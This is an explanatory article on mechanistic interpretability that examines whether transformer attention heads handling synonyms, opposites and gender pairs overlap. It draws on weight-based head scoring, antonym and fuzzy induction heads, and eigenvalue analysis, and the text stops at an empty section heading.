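# Whether the same attention heads handle synonyms, opposites and gender pairs in language models

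## Attention heads, word relations and four possible answers

A language model is a program that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which use attention heads to carry information from one position in the text to another and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) to process each position separately. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) studies models ranging from Pythia 6.9B, which has 1,024 heads (32 layers of 32), to Llama 3.1 70B, which has 5,120 (80 layers of 64).

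Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies what the parts of a trained model compute, have found attention heads with recognisable functions, such as copying a word that appeared earlier. This raises the question of which heads a model uses when it gives "big" as a synonym of "large", "small" as its opposite, or "queen" as the female counterpart of "king". The same heads might handle all three relations. Opposites and gender pairs, which both exchange one property for its counterpart, might also share some structure that synonyms lack.

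### How a transformer completes "The opposite of small is"

If each word is one token, the unit of text that a model processes, the prompt "The opposite of small is" has five tokens. A competent model continues it with "large" or "big".

Each position has a vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's initial embedding (the vector that stands for the word itself) and the output of every layer so far. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. At "small", it starts as the embedding of that word, and later layers may add the information that "opposite of" came just before it. The model makes its prediction from the vector at "is" after the last layer.

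The vector at "is" starts with no information about size, and an MLP cannot add what is missing because it has access only to its own position. An MLP at "small" can add that the word is an adjective of size, and an MLP at "is" can turn "small, opposite wanted" into "large" once that information has arrived. Only attention heads can move the information there, either directly or through positions in between. Some head must therefore move information about "small" whatever the relation, but it remains open whether any head does more than that.

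A head's output at position $i$ is

$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{i,j}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, $A_{i,j}$ is the share of attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are matrices that the model learned in training. Two further learned matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, produce the attention shares by scoring each available position against the current one.

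The formula splits into two parts. The QK circuit (for query and key) determines where the head attends. For example, at "is", the head might give most of the weight to "small". The OV circuit (for output and value) determines what the head then writes. If the head attends to "small", it might write a vector that makes "small" more likely, which is copying, or one that makes "large" more likely. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head attends is completely separable from what it moves. A head's QK circuit can therefore work for two relations while its OV circuit works for only one.

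Heads also work in parallel and add their results to the residual stream, so it makes sense to ask about one head at a time. But Elhage and colleagues developed the framework on small models with at most two layers and no MLPs, and they reported much less success in understanding MLPs. If the step from "small" to "large" happens in an MLP, the mathematics of heads will show how information moves between tokens but not how that step happens.

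A residual stream vector is hard to interpret directly, so researchers look for features, which are directions in a model's activations that each correspond to one recognisable property. They usually find them with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses each activation as a few active entries from a large dictionary. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (Diera and Scherp, 2026) used dictionaries of 32,768 entries. In the example prompt, one feature might be active on words for size and another on requests for an opposite.

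Ablation, one of two standard ways to intervene, switches a component off by setting its output to zero or to its average. If "large" loses most of its probability when a certain head is switched off, the model was relying on that head. The result should be compared with the effect of switching off random heads, because removing enough components of any kind will damage a model. Elhelo and Geva made this comparison using prompts about countries' capitals. Accuracy fell from 0.97 to zero without the heads their method had picked out, but only to 0.95 without randomly chosen ones.

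Activation patching replaces a component's output in one run of a model with its output from another run. For example, researchers can copy a head's output from the run on "The opposite of hot is" into the run on "The opposite of small is". If the answer moves from "large" towards "cold", the head carries information about the word. If they instead copy the output from "A synonym of small is" and the answer moves towards "little", the head carries information about the relation.

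### Synonyms, opposites and gender pairs

Synonyms have the same or nearly the same meaning, as "big" and "large" do. Synonymy comes in degrees, and *Lexical Semantics* (Cruse, 1986) opens its chapter on the topic with absolute synonyms and a scale of synonymity. Synonymy also holds between senses of words more than between the words themselves. A synonym of "hot" is "scorching" when it describes the weather and "attractive" when it describes a person, and its opposite changes too, from "cold" to "unattractive".

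Opposites come in several kinds. Gradable opposites, such as "large" and "small", are two ends of a scale with values in between, so a thing that is not large need not be small. Complementary opposites, such as "true" and "false", have nothing in between, so a statement that is not true is false. Directional opposites, such as "north" and "south", are opposite directions along a line. Converses, such as "above" and "below", describe one arrangement from its two ends. Cruse covers complementaries and antonyms in one chapter, and directional opposites and converses in another. He distinguishes antonyms from complementaries, but most work on language models uses "antonym" for all of these kinds.

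Diera and Scherp drew 1,000 antonym pairs from WordNet, a lexical database of English, and kept WordNet's overall balance of 66% nouns, 23% verbs and 11% adjectives. Words that mark points on a scale, such as size or temperature, are mainly adjectives. A finding about "antonymy" from this set may therefore be weak evidence about pairs like "large" and "small".

"Man" and "woman" differ in one property, gender, and so (mainly) do "king" and "queen", although a queen may also be a king's wife who does not rule. A single pair is enough to establish that two words are synonyms or opposites. But the well-known claim that "man" is to "woman" as "king" is to "queen" compares the relation within one pair to the relation within another, so a test on a single pair cannot confirm it. Opposites can be compared in the same way, by asking whether "small" is to "large" as "cold" is to "hot".

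The categories also overlap. Many people will give "woman" as the opposite of "man", and children learn "boy" and "girl" as opposites alongside "big" and "little". If a researcher's list of opposites contains gender pairs, the heads found for the two relations will overlap because the two lists share word pairs.

### Why some overlap should appear anyway

Word vectors, and later the embeddings in language models, are learned from patterns of use, so words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. This works well for synonyms but creates a problem with opposites, which linguists had noticed well before transformers existed. Scheible, Schulte im Walde and Springorum (2013), in *Uncovering Distributional Differences between Synonyms and Antonyms in a Word Space Model*, explain the problem using Cruse's observation that opposites seem both close and distant, partly because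 they share a dimension of meaning. "Hot" and "cold", for example, both describe temperature and differ only in being at opposite ends of that scale.

Almost anything that can be hot can also be cold, so the two words fit in the same places in a sentence. People give opposites low similarity ratings, but word vectors tend to put them fairly close together. In one comparison that Scheible and colleagues review, opposites even had more similar contexts, on average, than synonyms did.

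Opposites also tend to appear together. Scheible and colleagues describe 1991 work by Charles and Miller, who found "big" with "little" and "large" with "small" in the same sentence more often than chance would predict, as in phrases of the form "either X or Y". This matters more for attention heads than for static word vectors. A head connects positions within one text, so training on text that often contains both members of a pair can directly encourage a connection between them. The same presumably applies to "men and women" or "king and queen".

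So one would expect some heads to treat synonyms and opposites alike simply because both are pairs of closely related words. How far this goes is open to dispute, and Scheible and colleagues tried to show that synonyms and opposites do appear in different contexts. They reasoned that the nouns around an adjective don't help tell them apart, since a man can be happy, sad or unhappy, but the nearby verbs do, because a sad or unhappy man cries and moans while a happy man laughs.

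They took 97 synonym pairs and 97 opposite pairs of German adjectives and counted the words within five tokens of each adjective in a web corpus of about 880 million tokens. They built separate vectors from nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, then used a simple classifier to predict each pair's relation from the similarity of its two vectors. With verbs alone, a single cut-off on similarity sorted 66.5% of the pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Their best result, 70.6%, also used verbs, but counted them only in places where the two adjectives described the same nouns, and gave the classifier the difference between a word's similarity to its synonym and its similarity to its opposite. The same method with nouns was correct for 53.6%.

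That result refutes the strong claim that synonyms and opposites have indistinguishable contexts. It only modestly supports any further conclusion, because three pairs in ten still came out wrong under the most favourable conditions, and the vectors were far simpler than those inside a transformer.

Diera and Scherp repeated the comparison inside three language models and found that raw similarity barely distinguished the relations. In Pythia-70M, the smallest model, synonyms and opposites differed modestly at the embedding layer and not at all afterwards. In GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, the similarities for all relations converged until they were much the same.

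Yet a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the models' activations, could tell the relations apart. It chose among five options: synonym, opposite, more general term, more specific term and unrelated. On Llama 3.1 it recognised opposites 91% of the time, averaged over layers, and synonyms 72%. On Pythia-70M the figures were 65% and 46%. The activations therefore contain information that separates opposites from synonyms, even where overall similarity hides it. This doesn't show that any head uses that information, because a probe can pick up information that the model ignores. The probe's inputs also contained both words, in sentences like "The word A relates to B", whereas a prompt like "The opposite of small is" requires the model to find the second word itself.

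Because synonyms and opposites appear in similar contexts, the same heads are likely to respond to both, though some heads may still distinguish them. A high score on both is weak evidence that a head tracks either relation, since it may respond to any closely related words. Testing the head on pairs related in some other way, such as "small" and "size", would help rule this out.

### Three meanings of "respond"

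The claim that a head responds to "small" and "large" can mean three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

Saying that a head handles a relation may mean that the head attends from one word to the other. In "the large dog chased the small one", a head at "small" might give most of its attention to "large". The QK circuit determines this attention, and testing for it requires a text that contains both words. The prompt "The opposite of small is" would not work, because it doesn't contain "large".

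It may mean that the head writes one word when it reads the other, which depends on the head's OV circuit. Elhelo and Geva estimate this from the weights, without running the model. They pass the embedding of every word in the vocabulary through the OV circuit and convert the result into scores for every possible output word, which gives one large table per head. The entry in row "small" and column "large" shows how strongly the head promotes "large" when it reads "small". Their list of 20 relations includes both word to antonym and word to synonym, so they can look for heads that write either. The table doesn't show whether the head ever attends to "small" in a real sentence.

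Saying that a head handles a relation may also mean that the model's answer depends on that head, which only an intervention can show. Suppose a head copies "small" to the last position and an MLP there turns it into "large". Ablating the head removes the answer, even though the head never wrote "large" and would score zero for opposites in the kind of table just described. A head may also write "large" when it attends to "small" and still be unnecessary, because other heads do the same.

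Much of the apparent disagreement about shared heads could come from confusing the heads an answer depends on with the heads that write it. Two relations might share nearly all of the first kind and none of the second.

### Four accounts

According to the relatedness account, a head responds to any words of similar meaning or use, without distinguishing synonyms from opposites. Given "small", such a head would promote "little", "tiny" and "large" together, regardless of the task in the prompt. If this account is correct, heads that score high for synonyms should also score high for opposites and for related pairs that are neither.

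According to the separate-heads account, different heads serve different relations. Ablating the heads for opposites should therefore stop the model from correctly completing "The opposite of small is", but the model should still be able to give a synonym of "small" or the female counterpart of "king". In a model with a thousand heads, some will appear on the lists for two relations by chance, so a little overlap is consistent with the account. Statistical tests are needed to determine how much.

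The shared-reversal account holds that one operation reverses a property for both opposites and gender pairs. In an idealised model, "large" is represented as $c + u$ and "small" as $c - u$, where $c$ is everything the two words have in common and $u$ is a direction for size. A head whose OV circuit copies $c$ and flips the sign of $u$ will turn "small" into "large" and vice versa. If $u$ is instead a direction for gender, the same operation turns "king" into "queen". Synonyms need no flip, so the account predicts that removing the responsible heads will impair the model's handling of both opposites and gender pairs but not synonyms.

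Passing that test would not prove that the relations share an operation, only that they share a head. Elhage and colleagues report that a head often has 64 or 128 dimensions, and in the idealised picture each flip uses only one, so a single head could hold a flip for size and an unrelated flip for gender. Negative weights also don't prove that a head reverses anything. Elhage and colleagues found heads with strongly negative OV circuits that attend mostly to their own position, and suggested that these may be deleting old information from the residual stream.

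The last answer is the shared-route account, in which the same heads carry a word's meaning for every relation and a separate relation signal determines which answer the model gives. The relation signal is the information in the model that marks the prompt as a request for an opposite, a synonym or a female counterpart. If this account is right, ablating the heads that carry the word's meaning should hurt performance on all three relations. A more telling test is to patch the signal from "A synonym of small is" into a prompt for the opposite of "small", without changing the heads that carry "small". The answer should then switch from "large" to "little".

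The shared-route and separate-heads accounts are easy to confuse. Information about the word "opposite" has to reach the end of the prompt, and if one head carries it there, ablating that head will break opposites and nothing else. The head would then look dedicated to opposites, even though it doesn't process "small" or "large" and the route for those words is the same in every relation. Distinguishing the two accounts requires patching experiments that change the word and the relation one at a time.

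## What head weights show: heads that write synonyms, opposites or both

Researchers can use the weights alone to search every head in a model for ones that write opposites, synonyms or both. The search covers only the OV circuit, so it doesn't show whether a head ever attends to the words whose opposites or synonyms it can write.

### From weights to word scores

The table of scores that Elhelo and Geva compute for each head is a product of three matrices:

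$$M = E\,W_{VO}\,U$$

The embedding matrix $E$ holds one vector for each word in the vocabulary. $W_{VO}$ is the head's OV circuit written as a single matrix. The unembedding matrix $U$ converts a residual stream vector into a score for every possible next word.

Multiplying the embedding of "small" by $W_{VO}$ gives what the head writes when all its attention is on "small". The dot product of this vector with the column of $U$ for "large" is the score entered in the table for "small" and "large". Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens, so the table for each of its heads has roughly 17 billion entries.

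The formula applies the head's weights to the plain embedding of a word, but heads in later layers receive vectors that earlier layers have already changed. Elhelo and Geva partly correct for this by passing the embeddings through the model's first MLP before they apply the head's weights. They skipped this step for Llama 3.1 70B, where they got better results without it.

### A toy model with five coordinates

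An invented example helps show what these tables can distinguish. Each word in it has five coordinates: whether it is a size word, whether it refers to a person, whether it refers to royalty, its size polarity (1 for large, −1 for small) and its gender (1 for male, −1 for female).

| Word | Size word | Person | Royalty | Size polarity | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| large | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
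| small | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| man | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| woman | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| king | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| queen | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

If the unembedding uses the same coordinates, a word's score is the dot product of its row with the head's output. Three heads could all copy the first three coordinates but treat the last two differently.

| What the head does | Scores after "large" | Scores after "king" |
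|---|---|---|
| Erases polarity and gender | large 1, small 1 | king 2, queen 2, man 1, woman 1 |
| Reverses polarity only | small 2, large 0 | king 3, man 2, queen 1, woman 0 |
| Reverses polarity and gender | small 2, large 0 | queen 3, woman 2, king 1, man 0 |

The head that erases both coordinates passes on what kind of word it read but not which member of the pair it was. This is the simplest form of the relatedness account. The head that reverses only polarity writes the opposite of "large" but copies "king", as the separate-heads account would predict.

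The head that reverses both coordinates gives the right answer for opposites and gender pairs, but the two reversals are separable. Changing its entry for size polarity from −1 to 1 would make it copy "large" and still turn "king" into "queen".

The shared-reversal account needs something stronger, such as size and gender sharing a single coordinate, with "large" and "king" at 1 and "small" and "queen" at −1. One negative entry would then handle both relations, and changing it would break both. The scores in the last row of the table would stay the same, but after "large", the head would also give 1 point each to "queen" and "woman". Researchers could look for this kind of leakage in the tables of real heads.

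Synonyms behave differently from opposites and gender pairs. At this level of detail, "big" has the same coordinates as "large", so a head that reverses polarity lowers the scores of both words. A head that copies its input gives "large" and "big" 2 points each. It would do well on a test of synonyms even though it has no operation specific to them.

### How MAPS scores a relation

Elhelo and Geva call their method MAPS, for "Mapping Attention head ParameterS". For each relation $R$ they collect a list $D_R$ of word pairs $(s,t)$, such as "love" and "hate", and calculate

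$$\phi_R(M) = \frac{1}{|D_R|}\sum_{(s,t)\in D_R} \mathbb{1}\left[t \in \mathrm{topk}(m_s)\right]$$

where $m_s$ is the row of the table for the first word. In plain terms, the score is the share of pairs for which the second word is among the $k$ words that the head promotes most when it reads the first. Elhelo and Geva set $k$ to 10 for GPT-2 xl, Phi-2, Pythia 6.9B and Pythia 12B. They set it to 25 for Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, whose larger vocabulary contains more variants of each word. All six models date from 2024 or earlier.

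A head counts as implementing a relation if it scores at least 15%. To check this threshold, Elhelo and Geva generated random matrices with the same average and spread as the real weights in each layer. In five of the models, no random matrix reached the threshold for any relation. In GPT-2 xl, five random matrices did, compared with 250 of the model's 1,200 real heads.

That makes chance an unlikely explanation for the scores, but it does little to rule out copying. A head that copies its input preserves the similarities between words, which a random matrix scrambles. It therefore promotes words with similar embeddings, often including opposites as well as synonyms.

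The score also doesn't penalize a head for ranking other words near the top. The top ten words in the row for "small" could include "little", "tiny", "large" and "big", and the head would get credit for both relations. In the toy model, even the head that erases polarity would pass a test for opposites that counted the top two words. A high score for opposites therefore doesn't show that a head ranks opposites above synonyms.

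### Opposites score higher than synonyms

The lists contain 88 to 92 pairs of opposites and 142 to 154 pairs of synonyms. The number varies by model because both words in a pair must be single tokens. The table gives Elhelo and Geva's results, and its last column is calculated from the two counts before it.

| Model | Best head, opposites | Best head, synonyms | Heads for opposites | Heads for synonyms | Heads for opposites that fall short on synonyms |
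|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 xl | 0.38 | 0.21 | 12 | 7 | at least 5 |
| Phi-2 | not listed | not listed | 15 | 7 | at least 8 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.36 | 11 | 3 | at least 8 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.60 | 0.35 | 15 | 7 | at least 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.37 | 0.17 | 5 | 1 | at least 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.62 | 0.27 | 11 | 2 | at least 9 |

In all five models with listed scores, the best head for opposites scores about twice as high as the best head for synonyms. Part of the gap may come from the test, because a common adjective usually has one standard opposite but several synonyms. For example, the list pairs "vague" with "obscure", so a head that promoted "unclear" would get no credit for that pair, even though "unclear" is also a good synonym.

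Every model has at least one head above the threshold for synonyms, but Llama 3.1 8B barely passes. Its best head succeeds on about 26 of 154 pairs, and the threshold is about 23. Elhelo and Geva also scored heads for suppression, which means making the second word of a pair less likely. The best suppression scores for synonyms were below 15% in GPT-2 xl, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For opposites, the score reached 35% in Llama 3.1 70B, so some heads make "hate" less likely after "love". Such a head could be useful when the model has to produce a synonym.

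Elhelo and Geva don't report whether the best heads for synonyms are also the best for opposites, although the mappings they released should allow a direct comparison. Their counts do limit the possible overlap. Llama 3.1 8B has one head for synonyms, so at least four of its five heads for opposites must fall below the threshold for synonyms. Across the six models, at least 42 of the 69 heads for opposites must fall below it.

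This is only weak evidence that heads treat the two relations differently, because a head can fall below 15% on the harder list and still promote synonyms to some degree. The counts are also consistent with all 27 synonym heads writing opposites too.

Many heads implement several relations. Elhelo and Geva sort their 20 relations into four categories (algorithmic, knowledge, linguistic and translation). Of the heads that implement at least one relation, 38% cover more than one category in GPT-2 xl, 29% in Phi-2, 20% in both Pythia models and 11% in both Llama models. But synonyms and opposites are both in the linguistic category, so a head that writes only those two counts as covering one category.

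There can also be fewer independent mechanisms than heads. Llama 3.1 arranges its heads in groups that share some weights, and Elhelo and Geva found that heads in the same group often implement the same relation. The five heads for opposites in the 8B model may therefore represent closer to one or two independent mechanisms.

None of the 20 relations covers gender pairs. The closest is noun to pronoun, with pairs such as "Anna" and "she" or "viewers" and "they". A head that maps "Anna" to "she" preserves gender, so even a perfect score wouldn't show whether the head can reverse it. A head could also score well without using gender, by promoting "he", "she", "it" and "they" after every noun, since all four could fit into its top ten.

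### Do the heads write what their weights predict?

Elhelo and Geva compared the scores from the weights with what heads write when the model runs. They put each word into four short prompts, such as "This is a document about small", and recorded which words each head's output promoted.

When Elhelo and Geva forced each head to attend only to the word in question, the two measures correlated across a model's heads at 0.90 to 0.96 for opposites and 0.79 to 0.95 for synonyms. When the heads could attend freely, the correlations were 0.85 to 0.91 for opposites and 0.64 to 0.79 for synonyms. The weights are therefore a good guide to what heads write for opposites and a less reliable one for synonyms, where the surrounding text makes more difference.

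These prompts don't ask for a synonym or an opposite, so the correlations can't show that a model uses the heads to answer such a request. Elhelo and Geva ablated heads for 13 relations, but not for synonyms or opposites. The closest of the 13 is adjective to comparative, as in "big" to "bigger". Removing the heads for comparatives from Pythia 12B reduced its accuracy on that task from 0.91 to 0.20. Average accuracy on three control tasks also fell, but less, from 0.92 to 0.63.

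### Antonym heads and category induction heads

A 2024 experiment on smaller models applied a stricter test, but only to opposites. It covered 13 models with 70 million to 3 billion parameters and used 54 pairs of common words, such as "hot" and "cold" or "true" and "false". Each head's table, restricted to these words, has 108 rows and 108 columns. A row counts as correct only if its word's opposite has the highest score of all 108 words, so guessing would succeed about 1% of the time.

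The best head in Pythia-1B, head 1 in layer 9, was right for a little over 60% of the words. Some of its mistakes were reasonable, such as mapping "loud" to "soft" when the list paired "loud" with "quiet" and "soft" with "hard". Eleven of the 13 models appeared to have an antonym head of this kind, judging by eye from the tables.

In the two smallest Pythia models, with 70 million and 160 million parameters, the best heads were instead what the experimenter named category induction heads. These heads promote words from the same category as the input, including the input itself and its opposite. Pythia-1B also has a clear example, a head that maps "north" to "north", "south", "east" and "west". This head closely resembles the toy head that erases polarity.

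Pythia-1B therefore has heads of both kinds. The relatedness account fits its category induction head well, but it doesn't explain why the head in layer 9 ranks the opposite of a word above the word itself. A word is most similar to itself, so a head that responded only to similarity should rank that word highest.

The experiment is weaker evidence about synonyms. Its author described category induction heads as promoting synonyms and antonyms alike, but the word list consisted of opposites. The remark about synonyms rests mainly on these heads returning the input word, plus a few loosely similar words from different pairs, such as "big" and "tall". Elhelo and Geva's inspection of Pythia 6.9B gives one example with a real synonym. Given "aggrav", the beginning of "aggravate", the five words that head 1 in layer 16 promotes most include both "exacerb" (as in "exacerbate") and "help". One example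 proves little, but a head for related words should produce this kind of mixture.

Larger models were more likely to have a high-scoring antonym head, but in both the Pythia and GPT-2 families, the best head in the largest model tested scored lower than the best head in the next largest. The experimenter suspected that the larger models combine several heads to find an opposite, but did not test this.

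The experimenter also ablated heads in the four models with the highest-scoring heads. The text was a list of pairs, one to a line, so that after "true false" and "hot cold" the model had to continue "tall" with "short". The experimenter replaced the output of one head at a time with its average and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the second word of each pair. In two of the four models, ablating the head with the best score for opposites hurt these predictions the most.

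That result links the weights to behaviour only loosely. To do the task, a model also has to detect that each line contains a word and its opposite, and removing a head that helps with this will hurt performance even if the head never writes an opposite. The experiment also had no comparison list of synonyms or gender pairs, so it can't show whether the damage was specific to opposites.

### Negative eigenvalues and reversal

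The antonym heads also shared a property in the eigenvalues of their OV matrices. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches, shrinks or flips but doesn't turn, and its eigenvalue is the factor the matrix multiplies it by. A head copies whatever lies along an eigenvector if the eigenvalue is 1, erases it if the eigenvalue is 0, and reverses it if the eigenvalue is −1. The toy heads' eigenvalues are the factors they apply to the five coordinates: 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0 for the head that erases polarity and gender, and 1, 1, 1, −1 and −1 for the head that reverses both.

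In almost all the best-scoring heads of the 13 models, the largest eigenvalues were negative and had almost no imaginary part, which would indicate rotation. For the head in Pythia-1B, the size of these eigenvalues was close to 1, which suggests that the head reverses those directions without scaling them. Neither a random sample of heads nor the category induction head in Pythia-1B had this pattern. The other eigenvalues of an antonym head might belong to directions along which it copies the category, so that it writes another word for temperature after "hot".

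One would expect this if the heads reversed some directions and copied others. The experimenter tried to isolate and manipulate the reversing directions, but the results were inconclusive. One likely reason is that a model may represent a word differently when reading it than when predicting it. The head then also has to translate between the two representations, and single eigenvectors don't capture that translation. The experimenter noticed that the two words in an opposite pair often lay on different sides of these directions, more often than with randomly chosen eigenvectors, but didn't study this rigorously.

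Negative eigenvalues can also come from a head that suppresses the word it reads. For example, Elhage and colleagues suggest that some heads delete old information. Suppressing a word is different from writing its opposite. If a toy head reverses all five coordinates when it reads "large", it gives "large" a score of −2 and "small" a score of 0, the same score as "king" and every other unrelated word. To write "small", the head must keep the size coordinate positive while reversing polarity.

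Suppression and category induction together are enough to produce a reversal, though. If $A$ is the toy matrix that erases polarity and gender, $C$ is the one that reverses both, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which copies everything, then

$$C = 2A - I$$

The head that reverses both coordinates is therefore exactly the sum of a category head with double strength and a head that suppresses its input. After "large", the category head adds 2 points each to "large" and "small", and the suppressing head subtracts 2 points from "large". After "king", the same two heads together give "queen" the highest score.

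Neither of these heads is specific to opposites or gender. A model built this way would still use the same heads for both relations, but they would not work for synonyms, because suppressing "large" also suppresses "big". The heads would promote related words other than the one just read, which would look like a shared reversal operation in the model's output.

Real models have the necessary components. In five of their six models, Elhelo and Geva found heads that suppress the word they read, and head 3 in layer 15 of Pythia-2.8B both suppresses its input and promotes the opposite. It is not known whether any model combines these components in this way for gender pairs.

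Inspecting the eigenvectors wouldn't easily show whether opposites and gender pairs share a direction. The toy matrix $C$ has the eigenvalue −1 twice, so any mixture of the size polarity and gender directions is also an eigenvector. A program could return an equal mixture of the two, which would look like a single direction for both relations even though they are independent. Trained weights are unlikely to have exactly equal eigenvalues, but when two eigenvalues are nearly equal, small changes in the weights can change the eigenvectors greatly.

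Some ways of comparing weights discard the sign. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) associates heads with words by projecting each word's unembedding vector onto the subspace that a head's weights span and measuring the projection's length. This can identify a head that deals with size words. But in the toy model, a head that copies everything and a head that reverses polarity span the same space, so they would get identical word lists.

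### What a table for a single head leaves out

A head's table has one fixed row for each word, but in a real prompt, the head's input also depends on the earlier words. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined what heads write at the end of a prompt in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On "The antonym of push is", head 20 in layer 17 had "opposite" and "contrary" among the words it promoted most. On "A synonym for artistic is", the same head promoted "equivalent".

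This head is active for both relations, but in each case it writes a description of the task, and other heads write the answer. Its row for "push" in a MAPS table doesn't have to contain any opposite of "push", so a search for antonym heads could miss it. It might even look like a synonym head if it turns "antonym" into "opposite" and "synonym" into "equivalent".

An operation may also be spread over several heads. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the weights of a small four-layer language model into simple pieces, chosen so that the model needs only a few for any given input. In the attention layers, the pieces with recognisable functions typically span more than one head. If larger models are similar, the step from "small" to "large" could be divided among heads that each score below 15%, and MAPS would count none of them.

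## What attention patterns show: heads that match related words

A head that can write "small" when it reads "large" does so only if it attends to "large", and its QK circuit determines where it attends. To study this, researchers run a model on a text and record each head's attention pattern, which is how much each position attends to itself and to each earlier position.

### Induction and fuzzy induction

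The best-known attention pattern is induction. In a text of the form A B … A, an induction head at the second A attends to B and makes B more likely to come next. If "Marie Curie" appears early in an article, the head helps the model predict "Curie" after the next "Marie". This takes two layers of attention because B and the second A initially have no information in common, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains. A head in the first layer copies A into the residual stream at B, and the induction head then matches the second A with that copy.

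In fuzzy induction, the current word only has to resemble an earlier one. After "The large dog barked and the small", a head that matches "small" with "large" would attend to "dog", the word after "large", and make "dog" more likely. A head can therefore respond to a pair of opposites without attending to the earlier one or making either more likely.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) describes heads of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in 2024. Anthropic's tool for browsing attention patterns, also called HeadVis, gives each head an induction score, which is the head's average attention to B in literal A B … A sequences. Induction heads in early layers often copy literally, while those in middle layers match more loosely. The score compares tokens, so it doesn't track loose matches, and Luger and colleagues had to find those by looking at example texts.

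Luger and colleagues found fuzzy induction heads that match words across languages, opposites, items at the same position in different lists (such as the first item of each), and kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", which are also a gender pair. They don't say whether any single head makes more than one of these kinds of match, and they give no counts. The matches they list include no synonyms within one language, although a word and its translation are close to synonyms.

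The finding therefore fits both the relatedness account and the separate-heads account. It is also unclear whether gender matters to the match between "aunt" and "uncle", since a head that matches any two kinship terms would link "aunt" with "cousin" just as well. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, made the tool available for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models, which should make it easier to find any heads that match both opposites and gender pairs.

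### Loose matching, literal copying

Luger and colleagues explain a fuzzy match in a poem, where the second token of "gleam" attends to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" hasn't appeared before. They split the attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the position that attends (the query) and one at the position it attends to (the key). *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) also describes a method for doing this.

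In literal induction, the pair of features that contributes most is "the current token is X" with "the token after X". In the poem, a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line was paired with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound, so the head was still doing induction, but it was matching a sound rather than a specific token.

Luger and colleagues then found that the main contribution to the head's output came from a feature for "the current token is a line break", which led to a feature for predicting a line break. The same happens in a literal induction head. The loose matching occurred entirely in the QK circuit, while the OV circuit only copied.

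If fuzzy induction on opposites works the same way, a head could match "small" with "large" by pairing a feature for size words with a feature for the token after a size word. It would then also match "small" with "little". The same head could match "aunt" with "uncle" by pairing features for kinship terms, without an operation that turns one word into the other. This is an inference from the rhyme, since Luger and colleagues don't publish the same breakdown for opposites or kinship terms.

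A QK circuit can also use features more specific than overall similarity. Using probes, Diera and Scherp found that the activations contain information that separates opposites from synonyms, even though overall similarity does not. A head that compares overall similarity will treat the two relations alike, but one that reads the directions carrying this information could distinguish them.

### A GPT-2 head that avoids the word itself

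Head 5 in layer 1 of GPT-2 small (2019) attends from a word to other words in the same category, such as from "cat" to "dog" or "horse", and from "red" to "blue" or "green". But it doesn't attend from "red" to another "red", or to variants such as "Red" and "RED". When the text contains no other word from the same category, it attends to the marker at the start of the text.

A short research project traced this behaviour to the head's weights. Its author gave the model shuffled lists of words from several categories and ablated the components before the head one at a time. The pattern depended on the word embeddings and the first MLP, but hardly at all on word order or the first attention layer. The attention score between any two words could therefore come straight from the weights:

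$$\text{score}(x, y) = x\,W_{QK}\,y^\top$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the two words' embeddings after the first MLP and $W_{QK}$ is the head's QK circuit written as one matrix. When the two words are the same, only the symmetric part of the matrix matters, and the score becomes

$$\text{score}(x, x) = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(p_i \cdot x)^2$$

where the $p_i$ are the eigenvectors of the symmetric part and the $\lambda_i$ are their eigenvalues. A negative eigenvalue always lowers a word's score with itself. It raises the score between two different words if they lie on opposite sides of that direction.

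The table shows what this implies for synonyms and opposites in the five-coordinate toy model. It gives the attention scores when the model is processing "small", which has the same coordinates as "little".

| What the QK circuit does with polarity | Score for another "small" | Score for "little" | Score for "large" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Compares it | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Reverses it | 0 | 0 | 2 |

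A circuit that reverses polarity attends from "small" to "large", and attends less to "little" or another "small". If the GPT-2 head works like this, it should attend to opposites more than to close synonyms.

The results fit that prediction but don't really test it. The head's scores peak for word pairs with a similarity of about 0.95, not 1, and "east" doesn't attend to "eastern". But most of the project's categories, such as colours, days and animals, have many members and no opposites. One list included "sad", "happy" and "angry". There, "happy" is expected to attend to "sad", and "angry" to both, which would be a match between emotions rather than opposites. The project reports no scores for pairs like "big" and "large", or for "man" and "woman".

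The evidence that negative eigenvalues keep words from attending to themselves is better. The count of negative eigenvalues, 33 of 64, means little by itself, because a random symmetric matrix would have about as many. But when the author set the negative eigenvalues to zero or made them positive, words attended more to themselves, as expected, and still attended to other members of their category. The author didn't measure the effect on the model's predictions.

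### Same-set suppression

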